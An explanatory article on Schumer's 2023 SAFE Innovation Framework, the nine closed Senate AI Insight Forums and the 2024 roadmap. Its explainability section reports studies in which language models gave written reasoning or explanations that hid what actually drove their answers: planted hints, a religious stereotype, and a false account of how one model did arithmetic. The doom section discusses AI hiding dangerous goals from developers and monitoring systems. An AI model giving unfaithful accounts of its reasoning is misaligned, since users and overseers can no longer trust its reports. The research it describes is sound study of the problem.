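# Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework and the Senate AI Insight Forums

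## What did Schumer propose in June 2023, and on what reasoning?

The SAFE Innovation Framework is a set of principles for legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the US Senate majority leader, set it out in a speech on June 21, 2023. The letters stand for security, accountability, foundations and explain, and Schumer named innovation as the overriding aim. He also announced the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts, as a new way to prepare the legislation. The forums ran from September to December 2023, and the four senators who led them published a report of recommendations, the roadmap, in May 2024.

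### How a bill gets through the Senate

Schumer was Senate majority leader from January 2021 to January 2025. The majority leader heads the larger party in the Senate and schedules the chamber's business. When several senators want to speak at once, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first, according to the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders*. By custom, the leader or a senator acting for him also makes the motions that affect which bills the Senate takes up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*.

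A bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair chooses which of its many bills to consider. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses make short statements and members take turns questioning them, but a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Bills sent to the Senate go on a calendar, but many advance no further because the calendar only lists what the Senate could take up.

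To bring a bill to the floor, the leader can ask for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Otherwise he has to move to proceed, and senators can debate that motion, and later the bill, without limit until three-fifths of them (usually 60 of 100) vote to end debate. The House must then agree to the same text before it goes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the Senate majority's leaders as having few formal tools as a result and usually having to negotiate with the minority. In practice, Schumer could keep an AI bill off the floor more or less alone, but he could not pass one with only Democratic votes.

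He also took on the work of writing bills, which Senate leaders usually leave to individual senators or committees, as Jalonick (2023) pointed out in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*.

### The run-up

Schumer had announced a first version on April 13, 2023, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023). Its four "guardrails" (the senators' usual word for limits or duties on those who build or use AI) were labeled Who, Where, How and Protect. The one definite obligation was that companies would have to let independent experts review and test an AI system before each public release or update, and give users the results. Schumer tied the timing to China, whose government had released its own approach to regulating AI that week, according to the Senate Democrats' press release *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial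 Intelligence*. In the June speech, he mentioned audits in passing but did not repeat the testing duty.

Between April and June, Schumer mostly listened. By early May, he and his staff had met with close to 100 executives, academics and others, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Artificial Intelligence*. In those remarks, he said that anything the Senate did on AI had to be thoroughly bipartisan. He chose three partners, and the four senators made up the AI Working Group. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, led the Senate AI Caucus together. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had been the lead Republican on the innovation bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act (Ambrose, 2023).

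On June 6 the four invited their colleagues to three senators-only briefings. In the letter, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) said the first would cover the current state of AI, the second its frontier and how America could keep its lead, and the third how the US military, the intelligence agencies and their adversaries were using it. Antonio Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the first briefing on June 13. Schumer told the Senate the next day that he had left with "a mix of urgency and humility" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*).

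The other two briefings came after the speech. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, were among those who gave the classified one on July 11, according to Akin's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023). Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* reported that about 70 senators attended. That is a good turnout for a voluntary briefing, and it suggests that senators did not lack interest. The last briefing, on July 26, had presenters from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*.

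### The framework

Schumer spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a national-security think tank in Washington, and split his proposal into a framework and a process. He repeatedly called innovation "our North Star," according to the transcript from CSIS (2023). On innovation, he asked how to balance collaboration against competition among developers, and private AI systems against open ones. He also asked how much the federal government should do through taxes and spending, and whether it needed to do anything at all. Among these issues, he came closest to taking a position on competition, telling the audience after the speech that he did not want two or three companies to dominate and shut everyone else out.

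Security covers two largely unrelated concerns. The first is that foreign adversaries, or domestic groups bent on extortion or political upheaval, might misuse American advances in AI. The second is job loss. Schumer expected low-paid workers to suffer first, with trucking, manufacturing and energy perhaps next, and he warned that people with degrees in law, banking or software were not safe either. He compared AI to globalization, which he said raised overall wealth but eliminated tens of millions of jobs while Congress moved far too slowly to help. He wanted Congress to act earlier this time but did not say what it should do, and retraining, income support and limits on automation would all fit his words.

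Accountability covers what companies do to people with AI. Schumer's examples were firms that track children's movements or flood them with harmful advertising, businesses that prey on people with addictions or money troubles, and racial bias in hiring. He included intellectual property too, saying that musicians, writers and artists should get credit and compensation when someone else uses their work. The one-page summary, Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework*, also lists liability and misinformation. Schumer said certain practices should be out of bounds but did not name any to ban. He left open whether a developer who trains a system on copyrighted books owes their authors anything, and whether the developer or the business using the system should be responsible for harm.

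Schumer used "foundations" to mean democracy, especially elections. He feared that campaigns would soon release fabricated but believable footage of their opponents, perhaps as early as 2024, and that chatbots would try to persuade millions of voters individually. In the longer term, he worried that China's Communist Party would set the world's norms for AI if the United States did not. Asked about the European Union's AI Act and other foreign efforts, he replied that none had captured the world's imagination and that other countries would follow a good enough American system. The one-page summary uses its strongest verb on this point, saying the framework would "require" AI systems to align with democratic values "at their core". Neither text gives a test for whether a system does so or says who would apply it.

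The fourth pillar, explain, is much more demanding in Schumer's speech than in the one-page summary. In the speech he asked for explainability, which would require companies to build a way for users to understand, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. Companies would not have to reveal their algorithms, since that would hurt innovation and help adversaries. He called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI, because without it the other goals might be out of reach. The summary calls only for determining what information the government needs from developers and deployers, and what the public needs to know about a system. A company could meet a rule based on the summary with documents and test results, without explaining individual answers.

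Schumer proposed no bill or new agency, and he did not define AI. A month earlier, Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission with authority over AI providers, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI*. TIME judged the call for explainability the closest the framework came to a concrete policy. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI considered the vagueness useful, telling TechTarget that the framework gave policymakers time to understand the subject before they turned to specific legislation.

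### The process, and the argument for both

The second part of Schumer's proposal was to bring developers, executives, scientists, advocates, workers and security experts together in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". They would debate while senators listened, and he hoped they would reach consensus. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, his prepared text, lists ten topics, from copyright to "doomsday scenarios". Committees would remain the "key drivers" and still write the bills. He refused to set a deadline but said the work would take months, not years.

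Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) explained another purpose of the forums, which Schumer did not mention in the speech. They would let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant. Senators had reason to fear this, since they had been mocked for years over their questions to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, at a 2018 hearing.

Put in order, the reasoning behind the two parts runs like this:

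1. AI will arrive whether or not Congress acts, so standing aside only gives up influence over it.
2. Companies will not hold back on their own if their rivals need not, so the limits have to bind everyone.
3. If people come to think AI is unsafe, they will turn against it and innovation will stall, so guardrails serve innovation too.
4. Hearings, with each member asking questions for five minutes at a time, are too slow for a technology that changes this fast.
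5. The work must be bipartisan.

The second premise is the strongest argument for a law rather than voluntary promises. Schumer repeated it in July, saying that even well-meaning companies face "huge pressure" to drop protections that their competitors lack, according to FedScoop's *Schumer*. His reason for the fifth was that AI's changes will not discriminate between left and right, though the Senate's 60-vote threshold would have been a simpler and sufficient reason.

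Critics argued that Schumer's premises did not support his conclusion. He warned in the speech of a "total free-for-all" without new guardrails, but the R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* replied that no such vacuum existed, because consumer-protection, product-safety and anti-discrimination agencies already had powers that reach AI systems, and courts could apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The institute, which favors light regulation, also thought the plan was too broad to pass, since every added topic gives more senators and interest groups a reason to block it. Congress had failed for years to pass a law on driverless cars alone.

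Tech Policy Press' *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* (2023) made nearly the opposite objection, arguing that dozens of relevant proposals already existed and that Congress could start on them at once. Both objections bear on the fourth premise. If bills already existed and lacked only votes, a shortage of expert advice was not holding Congress up, and gathering advice faster would not help much. Axios added that recent hearings on AI had been fairly well received.

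### Does distrust stall AI?

The only evidence Schumer offered for the third premise was his conversations with experts. Some evidence has emerged since then, because Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law and the public has had time to react to AI without one.

So far, the premise looks wrong as a claim about whether people will use AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025, while the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

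Schumer's argument holds up better as a claim about whether people will let companies build. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire (2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, cited a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states. AI companies need data centers to train and run their systems, so this resistance could slow them down. But the opponents' stated reasons are utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Some of the votes may well express a wider dislike of AI, but the results can't show how many. Schumer seems to have been right that the public could get in the way, but he seems to have prepared for a different complaint, since nothing in the SAFE pillars would have lowered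 anyone's electricity bill.

### Can a system explain its own answer?

Schumer's speech demanded explanations that are simple and true and do not reveal the developer's secrets. For simpler systems, such as one that scores loan applications, some tools can list the main factors behind a decision. But TIME reported the week of the speech that even these tools often contradict each other. For the same decision, one might identify the applicant's credit rating as the main factor and another the applicant's income.

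The obvious way to get an explanation from a chatbot is to ask for one. The answer easily meets the first and third conditions, but it may not be true. TIME described an early test in which researchers from New York University and two AI companies, Cohere and Anthropic, asked language models which of two people seen fleeing an explosion, a Christian or a Muslim, had likely planted the bomb. The right answer was that nobody could know, but the models tended to pick the Muslim, and their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

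Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might have fixed this. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether it had in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones, but they illustrate why a user who sees only a fluent explanation can't tell whether it is true.

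Researchers can get better explanations by examining a model's internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The true explanation is short, and publishing it gave away no trade secret, so Schumer's three conditions can be met together. However, finding it took specialists with full access to the model, and their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is far from giving every user an explanation on demand.

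A law that followed the speech literally would therefore have required something companies could imitate more easily than provide. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's nonprofit research lab, told TIME in 2023 that such a rule would either stifle innovation or go unenforced. The more modest version in the one-page summary avoids this problem. The April plan for independent testing before release also avoids it, because an outside tester can measure what a system does without first establishing why.

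## Who took part in the AI Insight Forums, and what did they settle?

The AI Working Group held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. At each one, 15 to 22 invited guests talked around a table in a Senate building, usually for two or three hours, while the group's four senators moderated. Other senators and their staff could come and listen. The hosts kept out the press and the public and published no transcript.

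Guests sent in written statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office posted many of these online. Its *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of that forum's 17 guests. The rest of what outsiders know comes from remarks to reporters, interviews and leaks. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), compiled for Tech Policy Press, collects much of this material.

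| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | A notable exchange or proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | September 13 | General opening | 22 | Every guest raised a hand for a government role in regulating AI |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 | Some guests wanted a federal agency to license AI; others objected firmly |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 | Union leaders called for collective bargaining over AI at work |
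| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | The head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm, defended its product; a labor leader replied that such tools also unmask protesters |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | With an Adobe executive in the room, a critic pointed out that the company had sold fake images of the Israel-Gaza conflict |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Guests differed over whether the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts should cover chatbots |
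| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The actors' union and the film studios differed over digital replicas of performers |
| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risks | 17 | Schumer asked each guest for a probability of catastrophe |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | Technology executives asked for "big bets" on AI; a union president asked for strict oversight of the money |

Schumer had argued that hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for AI. The forums did not clearly give speakers more time. The fourth had 16 guests and lasted two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each even if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that she had no time to come back to discrimination in bank lending. When Miller asked Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, which other topics she wished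 the group had discussed, Mitchell wrote back "EVERYTHING". The format did let guests answer one another directly, which witnesses at a hearing seldom get to do.

### The guests and the senators

In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called the first group of guests "very balanced", but Miller estimates that around 60% of them were public figures from well-known technology companies, including Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The rest were researchers and representatives of civil rights groups, unions and the film industry.

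The later lists were more even. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia, so fewer than half came from industry. The civil society guests were not a single bloc in favor of stricter rules, since they came from unions, civil rights groups and think tanks as far apart as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation.

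The balance of guests varied a lot by subject. The workforce forum had leaders of five unions, four people from the technology industry, three academics and three people from think tanks. The national security forum had 21 guests, and Miller thought it was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Its guests came mostly from technology and defense companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, while two civil liberties groups and one union also took part. Schumer directed the first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had also been at the first forum. According to Miller's sources, Schmidt and most of the other industry guests called for more government money, and the group spent little time discussing whether that was wise.

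Senators' attendance dropped quickly. More than 65 came to the first forum, about two-thirds of the Senate. Around 20, including the four hosts, came to at least part of the second, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*. Besides the hosts, Miller's lists show 11 senators at one or both of the November 8 forums, five at the seventh, two at the eighth and five at the ninth. Only one of these senators, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican. The lists may have missed a few people, and about 60 staff members attended the second forum, so more Senate offices heard the discussions than the senator counts show. Even so, the forums were meant to prepare both parties for a bipartisan law, and by the end almost no Republican senators besides Rounds and Young were attending.

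Most senators who attended any forum attended only the first, so they heard the group of guests most tilted toward the big technology companies and missed the more balanced groups in November.

### The first forum

Schumer asked the 22 guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. He announced the result in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, and Michigan Public (2023) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who was there, gave the same account.

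Some guests suggested licensing or testing, but Schumer told reporters that "no consensus emerged yet," according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already proposed a new agency to license certain kinds of AI. Others at the forum preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* reported that guests also disagreed over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

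Musk compared AI rules to seat belts, which carmakers resisted for years despite clear evidence that they saved lives. But he said the forum's purpose was to understand the problem before anyone wrote rules. One guest proposed a $32 billion fund for the benefits of AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Roll Call that the guest was Schmidt.

The show of hands in September committed the executives to very little, since the question covered everything from a label on political ads to a licensing agency. The result also depended on who was in the room. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was not there for the vote. He came to the second forum, a week after publishing a manifesto that, in Miller's reading, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Schumer nevertheless opened that forum by recalling the vote. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown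 University professor and former White House adviser, thought this helped because it let the group skip the question of whether to regulate and argue about what to regulate and how.

Some senators did learn something. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" and said afterwards that the session had been extremely helpful.

### Copyright, likenesses and black boxes

The disputes at the seventh forum were more concrete, partly because many guests already had contracts or bills to argue about. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right for people to control digital copies of their voice and likeness. He endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and two Republicans. His union had just ended a months-long strike with a deal that gave members substantial control over such copies.

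Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, accepted that Congress could reasonably act against replacing actors without their permission. But he wanted the draft to protect free speech better before the studios supported it, and the studios also objected to any rule requiring them to label film scenes as made with AI. This was a disagreement about drafting, which committee staff could work on.

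The copyright dispute was harder to resolve. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, complained that AI companies had copied most of what news websites publish and trained their models on it, violating the sites' terms of service. He added that nobody outside the companies knew the full extent of the copying because the companies did not disclose their training data. Their usual defense is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist, argued that companies may say they cannot train a model without huge amounts of data when they just don't know how to do it with less.

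Rudin also made the most precise proposal on explainability. She works on interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow each step from input to answer. She wanted a law against black-box models, whose workings people can't follow, in high-stakes areas such as health care and criminal justice, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model.

Her rule avoids the main weakness in Schumer's explain pillar, that a chatbot's account of its answer may not be true. An interpretable model needs no separate account, because its steps are the explanation. The rule would also leave companies free to use a black box where it performs better. But the "unless" condition would be hard to put into law, because lawmakers would have to specify who must search for the simpler model, how hard they must look, and how small a gap in accuracy counts as none. The rule would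 also do little about general-purpose chatbots, for which no interpretable substitute of similar ability existed.

In his closing statement, Schumer said it was now clear that creators needed protection, which "may include" transparency about training data. He also said America had to remain the leading innovator in AI. His statement left the dispute between Schleuss and the AI companies largely unresolved.

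### The question about doom

Schumer began the eighth forum by asking each guest to give their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 30 seconds or less. P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that advanced AI will be disastrous for humanity, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks.

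Answers were "all over the place", one participant told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023), and some guests declined to give one. Schumer also declined when Axios asked him. Several people found it surreal to hear the question in the Senate. It has since become much more familiar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

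Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, put his number somewhere in the double digits and saw little point in being more exact. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%) would all be unacceptably high. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question. The danger is "not a probability, it's a decision problem," he said, because people are choosing what will happen, not forecasting the weather. On this view, the danger has no fixed probability because the senators in the room could help to change it.

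Russell also said that several guests had answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. No one outside the room can check this, because the hosts published no list of answers. Andrew Ng, one of the sceptics, who runs an AI investment fund, made the reverse accusation in his written statement, saying that large companies promote fear to bring in rules that shut out competitors and that nonprofits do it to raise money. Attendees told Miller that the room quickly dismissed the idea that companies were using fear in this way. Financial motives are a poor guide to who is right, because each side can point to some on the other.

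The sceptics' arguments deserve more attention than their motives. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that predictions of doom came with little or no data and could lead to misguided regulation. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave AGI roughly the same odds as other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, worked out an actual estimate for the next 100 years by multiplying three numbers:

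- The chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The chance that it gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

The result is one in 10 million. Ng rightly called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, since the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Someone who put the three probabilities at 10%, 50% and 20% would get 1% by the same method. Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps. An AI system that can hide a dangerous goal from its developers might well hide it from other AI systems too, which would make 1 in 100 too low for the second step.

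The first number, 1 in 1,000, is the most disputed. Ng defended it by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law, but a system can know this without being motivated to obey. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued that developers train language models to imitate people, so the models may absorb human-like goals, and that nobody can determine what those goals are or when they might become active. If he is right, the number is a guess about something no one could measure.

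Their policy proposals differed accordingly. Russell wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. At a minimum, developers would have to show that the system will not copy itself or break into other computers. Bourgon wanted a licensing office, a registry of advanced AI chips and eventually an international coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Ng wanted to regulate applications, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying technology, just as governments regulate cars and blenders but not electric motors.

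Bourgon and Ng disagreed sharply about AI's dangers, but both asked Congress to consider giving NIST more money to study them. Bourgon wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, while Ng expected the work to show that many of the fears were unrealistic. Both camps could have backed this measure without first settling who was right.

Schumer's own list of shared conclusions was less useful. Its first point, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), was that AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning that it can do both good and harm. He had used the same phrase two hours earlier in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), before any guest had spoken.

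### The case against closed doors

Two strong Senate critics of large technology companies led the objections. Hawley refused to attend the first forum and likened it to "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech, according to The Washington Times (2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent for making law. She also complained that senators had to sit and "ask no questions", according to Axios (2023).

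Outside groups worried more about who had access. A prominent AI researcher told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to hold a serious debate in a closed room tilted toward corporations (*Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). In October, the digital rights group Access Now and more than 85 others asked lawmakers to work closely with civil society. In May 2024, after the forums had ended, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a rival to the roadmap. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, as the rival was titled, called the process opaque and said Schumer should have held public hearings and marked up bills.

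In response, Rounds, one of the hosts, said that closing the doors would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and let senators feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. The hosts later wrote in the U.S. Senate roadmap that the forums complemented committee hearings and did not replace them.

The second answer is well supported. In the week of the first forum alone, three Senate committees or subcommittees held public hearings on AI. Hawley was the senior Republican at one of them.

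The first argument is weaker. If the forums were closed so that senators could ask basic questions without embarrassment, it made no sense to bar most of them from asking any, as the hosts did at the one forum most senators attended. Guests may have gained more from the privacy. Miller found that people at the fourth forum could speak more freely than at a hearing, though this also gave Clearview's chief executive a notable amount of the time. But guests also talked to reporters soon after leaving, and the written statements from the eighth forum are at least as blunt as anything reported from inside it. The closed doors mainly hid what senators asked and how guests answered each other, which written statements can't show.

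Schumer told reporters in September that later forums could be open to the public. All nine stayed closed.

### What the guests agreed on

Apart from a role for government, the clearest agreement came at the sixth forum. Guests largely accepted that AI legislation needed privacy rules. Most also thought that whoever is best placed to take reasonable steps against a harm should be liable for it, according to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. That principle only partly settles whether the developer or the business using a system should answer for the damage, a question Schumer had left open in June. One company may supply the data, another the model and a third the application, and each can say that another was better placed to act.

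Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat with two bills on AI in political ads, saw broad consensus for guardrails on AI in elections, but guests disagreed about labels. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that a labeling mandate could cover an ad just because it had automatic captions. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League said labels do too little. She said Adobe had marked its fake war images as synthetic when it licensed them, but that did not stop the harm once people spread them online.

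After the national security forum, Schumer said that guests agreed on the need for more investment in military AI. The guest list made such agreement very likely, but Matthew Biggs, president of a federal engineers' union, still warned there against "throwing billions of dollars out the window".

The forums did not settle the large questions about regulation: whether to create a new agency, whether developers need a license, how to treat open-source models, and what AI companies owe the people whose work they train on. Young said in late November that he had expected more disagreement and had seen little that was very significant. One likely reason is that the hosts never showed the guests the text of a bill, so nobody had to accept or reject a specific requirement. After the last forum, Rounds said the four senators had "five or six" bills in mind. He would not name them because he thought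 committees would be more willing to take up ideas that no one else had claimed.

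## What did the May 2024 roadmap recommend, and what did it leave out?

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. About 17 of its 31 pages are recommendations, and the last ten are an appendix on the forum guests. Most of the recommendations are addressed to Senate committees, and a few to federal agencies or companies. The group's four senators did not attach a bill. They described the contents as areas of consensus that deserved consideration by both parties.

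The roadmap's verbs show how much the four senators agreed on. Most recommendations start with "encourages". In the firmer ones, the senators "support" a federal privacy law and want committees to "develop legislation" against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In others, they ask committees to "consider" a bill or "explore" a question. The weakest wording, "consider whether there is a need", leaves open whether a problem exists. Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper", in one of the reactions that Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

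### The $32 billion

The roadmap's most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI to at least $32 billion per year "as soon as possible". Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported $32 billion over three years, while Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) gave it as an annual sum. Bloomberg was right, because the roadmap has the words "per year" and mentions no three-year period. Schumer may have added to the confusion in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* by calling it "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment.

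The $32 billion figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired. Schmidt reportedly suggested the same sum at the first forum. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* proposed doubling annual spending on non-defense AI research, from a baseline of $1 billion in fiscal 2020, until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The figure is $1 billion doubled five times, so it is more a growth target than an estimate of what the research would cost.

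*Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose 2024) reports that federal spending on AI R&D was about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, of which only $1.8 billion went to projects with AI as their core focus. This was roughly $29 billion a year short of the roadmap's target. Federal budget caps ruled out a large increase through regular appropriations, so the senators proposed closing the gap with emergency appropriations, which Congress can exempt from the caps. In fiscal 2025 the total was only about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

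The senators' spending list is also broader than the commission's. It includes repairs to NIST's buildings, election security grants, new government computer systems and unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act. The commission had wanted a new National Technology Foundation with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year. The senators kept the commission's spending total but left out the foundation. They gave no figure for defense, but Schumer told reporters it would probably be about as large as the non-defense total. At the eighth forum, Malo Bourgon and Andrew Ng both supported one smaller item, money for NIST to test AI systems.

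### What the pillars became

The senators named six pending bills:

| Bill | What the part they cited would do | Their wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers | "passing" it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act; AI Grand Challenges Act | Run competitions to solve hard technical problems | "funding" such programs |
| Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Let small firms spend federally backed loans on software | "clarify" |
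| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act | Have the government record jobs lost and created through automation | "encouraged by" |
| S. 3050, section 3 | Look for gaps in financial regulation | "supports" |

None of these provisions would require an AI developer to do anything.

The roadmap covered security in more detail than the other SAFE pillars, at least where it concerned foreign rivals. The senators wanted more money and staff for the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, the limits on selling sensitive technology abroad. They asked committees to look into security mechanisms built into advanced AI chips, and to work out "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. They also suggested that an AI system could be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department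 does with nuclear weapons data. Classification could burden a developer far more than any transparency rule. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, liked much of the roadmap but objected to classification and to new export controls, which he thought addressed "overhyped" apocalyptic risks.

To address job loss, the other half of the framework's security goal, the senators recommended retraining, better statistics and easier immigration for highly skilled workers. They also wanted companies to consult unions as they develop and deploy AI, but they did not mention collective bargaining, which union leaders had called for at the workforce forum.

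The senators took no position on most questions of accountability. They asked committees to consider whether Congress should add to the liability rules for developers, businesses and users, whether developers should disclose what data they train on, and whether the country needs a law against unauthorized copies of a person's voice or likeness. They were firmer about privacy, and specified that a federal law should cover how much data companies collect, how they secure it, what consumers can demand and what data brokers may do. They also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and treating them accordingly. They presented this ban as a contrast with China, and it was probably the easiest one to agree on.

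On the framework's "foundations" goal, the senators encouraged companies to label AI-generated election content and to add "robust protections" before the November vote. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee voted for three election bills that the roadmap does not name. Jalonick reported that the bills would ban deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, require disclaimers on political ads that use AI, and create voluntary guidelines for election offices.

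The roadmap weakened the explain pillar the most. In June 2023, Schumer wanted to require companies to let users find out why a system gave a particular answer. The roadmap asks committees to "explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". This retreat was sensible, because it is hard to get a true explanation out of a chatbot. The senators kept one useful point, that an opaque system may be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how a decision was made.

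### Would any of it bind developers?

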